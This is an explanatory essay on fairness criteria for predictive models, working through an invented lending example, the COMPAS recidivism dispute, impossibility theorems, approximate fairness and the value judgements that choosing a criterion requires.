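# Fairness judgements in machine learning: why they need justification and value judgements

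## What is someone claiming when they call a model fair?

Algorithmic fairness researchers, who work across computer science, philosophy and law, study when it is fair to use a predictive model on people. A bank may use such a model to estimate who will repay a loan, and a court to estimate which defendants the police will arrest again. Researchers have proposed many statistical tests, called fairness criteria, for whether a model is fair. Most require some rate to be equal between groups, such as men and women. A model can pass one criterion and fail another on the same data, so anyone who calls it fair or unfair is relying on some criterion, knowingly or not. Whether that criterion is the right one is a moral question that no one can settle from the numbers alone.

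### An invented lender

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in group A and 1,000 in group B, and wants a model to predict who will miss a payment in the coming year. The model learns to predict the outcome label, which here is the lender's record of whether a borrower missed a payment. Over the year, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B miss a payment, so the base rates, meaning the share of each group with the outcome, are 50% and 20%.

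The model gives every borrower a score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of a missed payment. Suppose it uses only three scores. In group A, 500 people get 0.6 and 500 get 0.4. In group B, 200 get 0.6 and 800 get 0.1. The lender flags everyone above a threshold of 0.5, so everyone with a 0.6. That threshold reflects a view about costs. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, shows that 0.5 is the best threshold if a false alarm and a missed case cost the same, and that a lender who minds false alarms more should set it higher.

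The lender does not act on the flags for the first year, so they cannot affect who pays. It then compares the flags with its repayment records. Each borrower was either flagged or not, and either paid or did not. The table of these four groups is called a confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed a payment (true positives) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, paid on time (false positives) | 200 | 80 |
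| Not flagged, missed a payment (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, paid on time (true negatives) | 300 | 720 |

All the usual rates come from these eight numbers. They differ in which people they count, and also in which people they divide by.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | true positives ÷ flagged | 60% | 60% |
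| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ flagged | 40% | 40% |
| Detection rate | true positives ÷ people with the outcome | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ people with the outcome | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ people without the outcome | 40% | 10% |

The false discovery rate and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same mistaken flags. Group B has 80 of these. The false discovery rate is 80 divided by the 200 people flagged, or 40%, and the false positive rate is 80 divided by the 800 people who paid on time, or 10%. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly explains the false positive rate with the formula for the false discovery rate.

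The lender's model fails two fairness criteria and meets a third. Demographic parity requires the model to flag equal shares of each group, but it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The model's false negative rates are equal, but a reliable payer in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The model does meet predictive parity, which requires that flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group, because 60% of flagged people in each group have it.

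The model also satisfies calibration within groups, which requires that, in each group, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Of the 500 people in group A with a score of 0.4, 200 missed a payment, and of the 800 in group B with a score of 0.1, 80 did. But calibration depends on the scores behind the flags. If the lender gave all its unflagged borrowers the same score, that score would correspond to a 40% risk in group A and a 10% risk in group B, and the model would fail the criterion even though the flags stayed the same.

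Each criterion has some appeal. The philosopher Brian Hedden explains the appeal of calibration by saying that without it, the same score would "mean" different things for members of different groups. Unequal false positive rates make it look as though the model needs less evidence for a positive prediction about one group than about another. But when base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no model can satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds, except in marginal cases.

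### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute in the field has much the same structure. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe (now Equivant), is software that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Race is not among the 137 questions it uses. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation published by the American news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, called the software "biased against blacks" in the line under its headline.

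The method is in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates, and they counted any score above "low" as a flag, a cut-off that Northpointe disputed. For 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, their counts give these rates:

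| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flag rate | 59% | 35% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the last two rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely not to have been flagged. The detection rates match in the invented example, but COMPAS detected 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white ones. Its false positive rates also differ, so it fails both conditions of equalised odds.

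Northpointe cited the precision row in its defence. It argued that its test was equally predictive for both races and that the pattern of errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. Outside researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp took the same side. Their paper, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed ProPublica's data and found similar rearrest rates within each risk band: 29% of white and 35% of black defendants in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS, but they objected that ProPublica had ignored the professional standards for test bias, which concern whether a score predicts equally well, and in the same way, for each group.

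ProPublica replied that this was a judge's perspective and that a defendant's was different. A judge who sees a score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to flag him anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a tool might be unbiased for the sentencer while "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". In the same reply, ProPublica then confused the two perspectives by describing the 45% as the share of black "higher risk" defendants whom the software had misclassified. That share, the false discovery rate, was 37% for black defendants and 41% for white ones, so on this measure the disparity runs slightly the other way.

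Neither side persuaded the other, and COMPAS stayed in use. In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a jail in New Mexico, Severson (2026) describes it as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, used by hundreds of American jurisdictions.

### From the number to the verdict

Very little of this dispute was about the counts. The two camps looked at largely the same table and gave opposite verdicts, and it helps to write the verdicts out as arguments. ProPublica's goes roughly like this:

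1. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45% of the black and 23% of the white.
2. A tool wrongs the members of one race if those of them who will not reoffend run a much higher risk of a flag than their counterparts of another race.
3. So COMPAS wrongs black defendants, and is unfair.

The first line is a measurement. The second is a normative premise, a statement about what ought to be or what someone owes to people. The third is the fairness judgement. ProPublica never stated the second line in these words, but its verdict needs something like it. The defence of COMPAS has the same form. It starts with the measurement that a given score goes with about the same chance of rearrest for both races, adds the premise that a tool treats the races fairly if its scores mean the same for each, and concludes that COMPAS treats them fairly.

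Without the second line, the conclusion does not follow. A person can accept every count from Broward County and still deny that COMPAS is unfair without contradicting himself. If the counts entailed that COMPAS is unfair, he could not. An example from a different setting supports the same point. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet. The organisers cannot measure height, so they predict it from people's strides and exclude those with long ones. In his example, they wrongly exclude 50% of the men who are short enough to go safely, but only 20% of such women. That gap is wider than the one in Broward County, yet it is hard to feel indignant about it.

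Long also imagines a programme that uses the COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. The false positive rates stay the same, but a false positive is now someone who gets money he did not qualify for. To equalise the rates, the programme would have to set a higher bar for black defendants than for white ones. People who objected to the original disparity on behalf of black defendants would presumably not want that. Their objection therefore depended on what being flagged does to people and on who those people are, rather than on the inequality of the two percentages in itself.

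Defining "fair" as "has equal false positive rates" does not remove the need for a normative premise. Under that definition, the measurement would entail the verdict, but calling the model "unfair" would only restate that the two percentages differ, and a county could reasonably ask why it should care. Any answer would reintroduce the normative premise.

Much of the technical literature has left this premise unstated. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, complain that papers proposing a criterion usually argue for it from its mathematical properties and seldom explain its moral assumptions. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, catalogued choices and assumptions that researchers often make implicitly. Nearly all the criteria require equality of some quantity, and *Algorithmic Unfairness through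 the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) treats this as a problem of "emptiness", because one has to look at a metric's normative underpinnings to know where it applies. Fairness also doesn't always mean equality. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) gives the example of affirmative action, which deliberately departs from strictly equal treatment. Its supporters think fairness requires that departure, and its opponents call it reverse discrimination.

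A slogan cannot serve as the premise either. Everyone in the COMPAS dispute could accept the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the maxim supports both sides, because two defendants can be alike in their score or alike in what they go on to do. Even a fairly definite ideal does not determine a metric. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that getting from an ideal to a metric takes further value judgements, and that two metrics based on the same ideal can give different verdicts on the same case.

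The premise also has to include a limit on how large a disparity is acceptable. Commentators on both sides treated precision of 63% and 59% as close enough to equal, but nobody treated false positive rates of 45% and 23% that way. *Fair Enough?* (2023) asks how anyone should decide that a disparity is small enough, and discusses a rule of thumb that looks for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations from what one would expect if selection had nothing to do with group membership. Such a test estimates how easily chance could have produced the gap, but it does not show whether a real gap of that size is tolerable. Flores and colleagues point out in their critique of ProPublica that even a trivial difference reaches statistical significance in a large enough sample.

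It also takes more to establish that a model is fair than that it is unfair, because a model is unfair if it breaks even one requirement of fairness. Passing a fairness criterion shows at most that the model meets one of those requirements. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity at all. Jailing people for what they might do would still be open to the objection that it fails to respect them as responsible agents, and the defendants might still have no real way to contest their scores. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness criteria, regards the criteria as diagnostics at best, and a bad result as a reason to examine the whole system of decisions around the model.

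The measurement still matters, because an argument with a false first premise fails whatever one's morals. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their two-year dataset for Broward County, which put the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting it also changes precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's first premise still holds and the disagreement over the second remains.

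### Two kinds of value

Philosophers of science divide values into epistemic and non-epistemic ones, a distinction that helps sort complaints about a model. An epistemic value is a quality that people prize because it serves truth or knowledge, such as accuracy or consistency. A non-epistemic value is a moral, social or political good, such as equality or safety. COMPAS drew complaints of both kinds. When one of two defendants reoffended sooner, it ranked the pair correctly 63.6% of the time by ProPublica's calculation and 68% by Northpointe's own. Both figures are below 70%, the level considered satisfactory under a rule of thumb that Northpointe itself cited. This criticism is epistemic and would apply even if all the defendants were of one race. The charge that the errors fall too heavily on black defendants is non-epistemic because it appeals to equality.

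The border is less clear than this suggests, because some philosophers state the requirements of fairness in epistemic terms. Hedden thinks the only statistical criterion that is plausibly necessary for fairness is a version of calibration within groups, because a score should be equally good evidence about everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view alongside that of Benjamin Eva, who thinks each group's average score should mirror its base rate. Other writers in the same survey emphasize other considerations, such as whether the people who use a model care equally about each group.

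Even the epistemic views rely on a normative premise. A weather service whose forecasts are well calibrated for the coast and badly calibrated for the hills has an epistemic defect, but it would take a further argument to show that it treats people in the hills unfairly. Hedden and Eva hold that a court or a bank owes people scores of a certain evidential quality, which is a moral claim. Treating accuracy in general as a matter of fairness also requires a normative premise. In ProPublica's reply to Northpointe, the law professor Danielle Citron says that "the whole point of due process is accuracy", and her reason is that accuracy keeps people from facing false accusations. She wants accuracy for the sake of the accused, whereas a statistician may want it because an accurate score is closer to the truth.

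## Can mathematics decide between fairness criteria?

In 2016 several teams of researchers proved that practically no model can pass both ProPublica's and Northpointe's tests when base rates differ as much as they did in Broward County. The proofs are short and explain much of the COMPAS dispute, since the two sides would have had much less to argue about if a model could pass both tests. But the proofs do not show which side was right, and every technical way around them depends on a value judgement.

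### Why the rates are tied together

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derives the result for flags from a single equation. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, TPR is the detection rate (true positive rate), PPV is the precision (positive predictive value) and FPR is the false positive rate.

1. In the group, p × N people have the outcome. The model flags a share TPR of them, which makes p × N × TPR true positives.
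2. If 60% of flags are right, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so the model produces p × N × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome. N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any group and any model that flags at least one person with the outcome. The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome. For the invented lender, the odds of a missed payment are 1 in group A, where half the people miss a payment, and 1/4 in group B. The lender's model has the same precision and detection rate in both groups, so its false positive rate must be four times as high in A (40%) as in B (10%).

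To bring group A's false positive rate down to 10%, the lender has to change at least one of its other two rates.

| | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B now | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Group A now | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Group A, keeping detection at 60% | 86% | 60% | 10% |
| Group A, keeping precision at 60% | 60% | 15% | 10% |

In the third row, the lender still catches 300 of the people in group A who will miss a payment but wrongly flags only 50 reliable payers, so about 86% of the people it flags in A (300 of 350) will miss a payment. The model would then meet equalised odds but fail predictive parity, because a flag would be much stronger evidence about someone in A than about someone in B. The lender can't do this with its present scores. It would need new information to identify 150 of the 200 reliable payers it now wrongly flags.

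The lender could achieve the fourth row without new information by flagging a random quarter of the 500 people in group A with a score of 0.6. It would catch 75 people who miss a payment and wrongly flag 50 who pay. But it would now overlook 85% of the missed payments in group A and 40% of those in group B.

The lender could also meet equalised odds by leaving the predictions for group A unchanged and making those for group B worse. If it flagged, at random, 76% of the people in B with a score of 0.6 and 36% of those with a score of 0.1, B's detection rate would stay at 60% and its false positive rate would rise to 40%. This would flag 240 more reliable payers in group B and help no one in group A. Precision in B would fall to 27%.

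The same equation accounts for much of the gap in ProPublica's table. The base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants correspond to odds of 1.04 and 0.64. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both races and had detected the same share of reoffenders in each, black defendants with no new arrest would still have been about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as white ones. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mainly because COMPAS also detected a larger share of black reoffenders. A stricter cut-off than ProPublica's disputed one would not have closed the gap, since Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7. Some imbalance must remain at any cut-off where precision is equal but base rates differ.

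The equation allows only one exception, a model that never flags anyone wrongly. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates.

### The same conflict between scores

Chouldechova's equation is about flags, so one might hope that the trouble comes from cutting a score in two. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, dashed that hope by proving a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

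- calibration within groups;
- people without the outcome have the same average score in each group;
- people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The last two conditions, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class, are versions of equalised odds for scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have the same base rate or the available information allows perfect prediction.

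The proof takes two equations, and the lender's numbers will do to show it. Suppose that some model meets all three conditions. Let x be the average score of people who pay on time and y the average score of people who miss a payment. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who miss a payment, since 100 people with a score of 0.6 have scores that sum to 60, and 60 of them miss a payment. So:

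Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

Dividing the equation for A by 500 and the one for B by 200 gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model predicts perfectly, giving every reliable payer a score of 0 and everyone who misses a payment a score of 1. The lender's model is calibrated but not perfect, so its averages must differ between the groups. Reliable payers average 0.48 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and people who miss a payment average 0.52 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

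If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The simplest gives everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between borrowers. Equal base rates therefore make it possible to meet all three conditions together, but they don't guarantee that a useful model will do so.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a loan officer who estimates risks by intuition. The psychologist Richard Darlington had proved a similar incompatibility for ability tests in 1971, so the conflict was not wholly new in 2016.

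### What follows, and what does not

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions, so a law that required all three would be impossible to obey. A law could require one of them, but at least one of the others would then go unmet. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill to require equal error rates across groups in pretrial risk tools. The bill did not pass in that form. If it had, the state would in effect also have chosen to give up equal precision, whether or not its legislators knew.

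Mathematics does not determine which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they are not recommending how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. That doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Mathematics also cannot settle whether a hospital should spend its budget on cancer drugs or hip replacements, but there can be better and worse reasons for the decision.

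These results show "the impossibility of fairness", as people sometimes call it, only if fairness requires every one of the conditions. Ben Green and Lily Hu have objected to treating a conflict between metrics as a limit on fairness, and people with quite different moral views can make the same objection. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that the popular criteria are mostly bad measures of fairness. On this view, the theorems show that several flawed criteria conflict with each other, which matters little. Someone who thinks that fairness requires calibration and that error rates are irrelevant would see no dilemma in the theorems.

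Green reaches a similar conclusion from what might be called the left. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of the three researchers who proved the 2016 theorem, describes his view. Green would first identify an inequality, then ask which reforms would reduce it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. A fairness metric matters to him only as far as it serves that purpose, so he doesn't consider it a tragedy when two metrics conflict. The survey treats this view sympathetically but points out that the theorem still applies if a court uses predictions to offer support instead of detention. When base rates differ, any estimate of who needs help will be miscalibrated or have unequal errors, though people may mind this less, as in Long's example of the programme that hands out cash.

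Some have also used the theorem to argue against using risk scores at all. According to the survey, Richardson and others cited it in a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that opposed statistical risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system. But the theorem also applies to judges who predict risk in their heads. It could support a case against basing bail on predictions, but it gives no reason to prefer a judge's predictions to a computer's.

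The two exceptions suggest practical steps. A lender could look for better information, since fewer mistakes leave less to distribute unequally. A society could also address the causes of the differing base rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) draw this lesson in *The Possibility of Fairness*, but a county that has to decide on bail now can't wait for these improvements.

### Settling for nearly equal

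Bell and colleagues are best known for asking how many of the conflicts disappear if a gap of, say, five percentage points is acceptable. The theorems concern exact equality, which hardly anyone who builds models insists on.

For the two error rates and overall accuracy, they give a formula. Suppose the two groups' base rates differ by d and the tolerance is t. Of all the combinations of false positive and false negative rates that one group could have, the share for which the other group can be within tolerance on all three measures is 4t/d − 4t²/d². With base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of five points, the share is 75%. For the lender, whose base rates are 30 points apart, it is 56% at the same tolerance.

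Equal precision is harder to satisfy than equal accuracy and gives no such simple formula, so they had a computer count the solutions on a grid. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points instead of none raised the number of workable combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. They conclude that with a margin of 5 points, one can often meet all three conditions (equal precision and both equal error rates) when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

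They then examined five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and American census data. For 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a sensitive attribute, they looked for a set of people whom a model could flag while keeping all three rates nearly equal across groups. They found one in all but three cases. Whether such a set existed depended on the overall base rate as well as the gap between groups. In the American data on travel times, the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, but suitable sets still existed because the rates were not far from 50%. For the Ukrainian exam in German, where rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points but the overall rate was only 11%, no suitable set existed.

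This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the program that searched for these sets knew everyone's actual outcome, which no real model does. The result shows that a suitable list of people exists, but the paper leaves open how to find a model that would produce it. The result is also consistent with an approximate version of the theorem, which Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016. In that version, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. A tolerance of five points is evidently too large for this to rule out such sets in many datasets.

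Choosing the tolerance is a value judgement. A gap of five percentage points between groups' false positive rates may be trivial for film recommendations but outrageous for pretrial detention. Bell and colleagues accept this and say that stakeholders and experts should set the tolerance before anyone builds the model. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. If an auditor compares black women, white women, black men and white men instead of just two races, the largest gap in base rates usually grows and never shrinks, so fewer models pass.

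Another way to relax the conflict is to let the model abstain. The survey of responses to the theorem describes systems that decide only some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the two groups have the same base rate among the cases the model decides, it can meet every criterion on those cases. The lender could do this by letting its model decide only about people with a score of 0.6. In each group, 60% of these people miss a payment and the model flags them all, so every rate is equal. But the loan officers then face a worse conflict, because they must decide about 500 people in group A with a 40% risk and 800 in group B with a 10% risk. Among these people, the odds of a missed payment are six times as high in A as in B, compared with four times when all cases are included.

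### Ratios and differences

A tolerance also needs a way to measure the gap, and the usual measures give different results. If a college accepts 2% of applicants from one group and 4% from another, the difference is two percentage points for both acceptances and rejections. But the ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.5, which looks very unequal, while the ratio of the rejection rates, 98% and 96%, is 1.02, which looks almost equal.

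The ratios describe the same decisions about the same people, so no further fact about the college could show which one is correct. The ratio of acceptances and the difference between the rates both measure something real. The first matters to someone who cares about the chance of getting a place, since one group has half the chance of the other, and the second tells us how many applicants would be treated differently if the rates were equal, which is two in every hundred.

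Under the four-fifths rule of thumb for hiring, American regulators treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a warning sign. The college would fail this test badly, but it would pass a rule that allowed a difference of five percentage points between the rates.

This matters for approximate fairness. Suppose that the lender has the staff to contact only 105 borrowers, so it randomly picks 15% of the people it has flagged in each group. In group A it contacts 75 people, of whom 45 will miss a payment. In group B it contacts 30, of whom 18 will. Precision is still 60% in both groups, and the detection rate is now 9% in both. The false positive rates are 6% and 1.5%, a gap of 4.5 points, so the lender meets all three conditions within a margin of five points, although its predictions are no better than before. Bell and colleagues, who measure gaps as differences, found that a tighter limit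 on how many people a model may select can make their conditions easier to meet, and called this perhaps counter-intuitive. Part of the reason is that the difference between two small rates must also be small. The ratio between the false positive rates hasn't changed. A reliable payer in group A is still four times as likely to be contacted as one in group B, as the equation requires whenever precision and detection are equal across the groups.

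Ratios, however, are unstable when numbers are small. If each group at the college had 100 applicants, accepting a third person from the disfavoured group would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors habitually compare one number with a fixed cut-off, such as the four-fifths rule, and that this raises false alarms for small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and report the smallest disparity the data could reveal. These tests are a real improvement, but they still leave a choice about the burden of proof. They start from the hypothesis that the model is fair and reject it only if there is enough evidence, which there often won't be for a small group. An auditor could equally well presume a disparity and require the company to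 show that it is small.

### Maximising utility instead of equalising rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, weighing the costs and benefits of acting, and applying the same threshold to everyone, without trying to equalise rates at all. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. Detention has a cost c to the defendant and the public. It prevents a crime with probability r, and preventing a crime has a benefit b. Detention does more good than harm if r × b is greater than c, which means r must be greater than c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the threshold is 50%.

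In a longer paper under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show what this means for diabetes screening. They estimated the risk of diabetes for about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of the Asian and 9% of the white adults had the disease. At a recommended threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of the Asian and 69% of the white adults, which violates demographic parity. The false positive rates would be 79% and 67%, so they are unequal too. (The four-fifths rule would pass the screening rates, with a ratio of 0.85, but would fail the shares left unscreened, with a ratio of 0.61.)

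Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. They would then skip some Asian patients whose risk justifies a test, and test some white patients whose risk is too low to justify one. Patients in both groups would be worse off, and no one would clearly benefit.

Economists call the underlying problem inframarginality. A small change to a threshold alters what happens to people close to it, but error rates also depend on everyone far above or below it. If a thousand people at very high risk joined one group, its false positive rate could change even if the doctors treated every existing patient as before. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility in this way achieves demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

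I find little to object to here in the medical case, one might say, and yet bail is another matter.

 

The screening argument works well because the patient who bears the inconvenience of a test also benefits from early treatment. Detention mostly harms the defendant, while the benefit goes to whoever would have been the victim. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the harms and benefits largely stay within the same community, since most victims of violent crime know the offender. Even if that is so, a defendant who would have committed no crime is not compensated by his neighbours' safety. To weigh his loss against their gain, a court must assume that it may add up benefits and harms across people, an assumption that many moral philosophers reject or restrict.

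Even someone who accepts it has to put a value on b and c. A 1.5% threshold for diabetes implies that early treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. For recidivism tools, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. If a false negative is k times as bad, the best threshold is 1/(1 + k), so these estimates give thresholds of 28% and about 6%. Both are below the rearrest rates in COMPAS's low-risk band (29% for white and 35% for black defendants). A judge who accepted either estimate would therefore have reason to detain the average "low-risk" defendant. Anyone who finds that absurd is disputing the value judgement behind the threshold, which statistics about COMPAS can't settle.

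Using a single threshold also means assuming that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that detaining black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white defendants, which could justify separate thresholds. They also allow exceptions where money or places are scarce, or where a decision about one person affects others. So group differences may still affect decisions through the harm assigned to errors, even though the method excludes them as a constraint.

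None of this refutes the approach, and its proponents acknowledge that it depends on value judgements. They call it consequentialist and grant that someone might favour rules about process on principle. They object that people who impose a parity criterion seldom explain why it is worth the harm it does. A defendant's lawyer or a voter can at least dispute an explicit weighting of one harm against another.

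### Frontiers and exchange rates

When people disagree about how much weight different goods deserve, they can plot the options without settling the weights. Corbett-Davies and colleagues do this for an imaginary college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The admissions committee wants students who are likely to graduate and more students from a disadvantaged group. Each possible policy is a point on a graph with these two goods as its axes. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that can't be improved on one axis without a loss on the other.

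Every member of the committee would reject a policy below the frontier, since some other policy offers more of both goods. Imposing any of five fairness criteria from the literature on causal fairness led only to policies below the frontier. Two of the criteria allowed only a lottery in which all applicants have the same chance. However, a policy that meets a simpler criterion, such as demographic parity or equal false positive rates, can sometimes lie on the frontier in a problem of this kind.

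This is useful because it removes options that the committee has no reason to choose by its own standards. But which options it removes depends on the axes. If a committee member thinks that applicants have a claim to equal error rates, and not merely that equal rates might produce a better class, then the graph omits something she values. Adding a third axis for it could return some of the rejected policies to the frontier.

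We can use mathematics to calculate the trade-offs along the frontier. Suppose the lender lowers group A's false positive rate from 40% to 10% by flagging only some of the people with a score of 0.6, chosen at random. It spares 150 reliable payers but overlooks 225 more people who will miss a payment, or one and a half for each reliable payer spared. Chouldechova gives a similar calculation for sentencing. If a high score adds a fixed time to a sentence, black defendants who won't reoffend serve longer on average than white defendants who won't reoffend. The difference is the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an added year, it is about eleven weeks. Amsterdam faced similar trade-offs when it tried to build a fair model for welfare applications.

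Enforcing a fairness criterion sometimes barely reduces accuracy. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and others on four public policy problems, where the researchers made false negative rates more equal with almost no loss of precision. The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the outcome label, because accuracy means agreement with that label. Blum and Stangl, whom the survey cites, found that if the recorded data are biased in certain ways, imposing equal error rates can make decisions match the true outcomes more closely. A loss of accuracy measured against biased labels may therefore not be a real loss.

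When two goods really do conflict, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and that requires an exchange rate between them, which may not exist. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if no common scale measures the value of both. A standard test is to ask whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Imagine a committee member who can't say whether a class with more students who are likely to graduate is better or worse than one with more disadvantaged students. If she thought the two classes exactly equal in value, adding one more likely graduate to the first would make her prefer it. If she still can't decide, she wasn't treating them as equal, and there may be no exchange rate for a questionnaire to uncover.

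She still has to vote, and can have reasons for her vote. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point to surveys that asked Americans how they would balance competing aims in programmes that use algorithms to allocate government benefits. Such surveys are useful for learning what people want, but adopting the average answer as policy also requires believing that policy ought to follow the average answer, even when this leaves a minority worse off.

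### Tools that recommend a criterion

Some researchers have tried to make the choice easier with decision trees. The team behind the auditing toolkit Aequitas designed the Fairness Tree, in which the user answers a series of questions to arrive at a metric. The user chooses whether to focus on who gets selected or on who suffers errors, and states whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. The tree then leads to metrics for people wrongly flagged if the intervention is punitive, or for people in need who were left out if it is assistive.

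A tree like this can stop a team from picking whichever metric its software reports first, but its branches already contain a normative premise. Someone had to decide that wrongful flags matter most when a flag is a punishment, and the user still has to answer moral questions. A team may also need more than one metric. Bell and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, and wants both to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils and to avoid passing over pupils in one group who badly need help. They mention the Fairness Tree with approval but think researchers still have to talk to the people the model will affect.

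Whether an intervention punishes or helps is easy to answer for tutoring but hard for bail. Detention is effectively a punishment for the defendant, so from his position the tree would recommend the false positive rate. But detention protects anyone he might attack, and from their position the main concern is the release of a dangerous person. The user has to choose between these positions before the tree can recommend anything.

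## What does each criterion assume about justice and about the world?

American psychologists faced much the same choice half a century before the COMPAS dispute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by most employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests these institutions used were illegally discriminatory. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the research that followed between 1966 and 1976 and find many of the criteria that computer scientists proposed again decades later.

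### The testing debate of 1966 to 1976

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias. A test is biased, she wrote, if the performance it predicts for members of a group is consistently too high or too low. She compared scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still be unfair to a group with a lower base rate of success. He wanted colleges to select from each group in proportion to the share of that group who would succeed.

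Nancy Cole's criterion, set out in *Bias in Selection* (Cole, 1972), requires that individual applicants who would succeed have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Computer scientists now call this equality of opportunity. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for applicants who would fail, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described the two requirements together in 1976. They and Robert Linn also described versions of predictive parity, without endorsing them.

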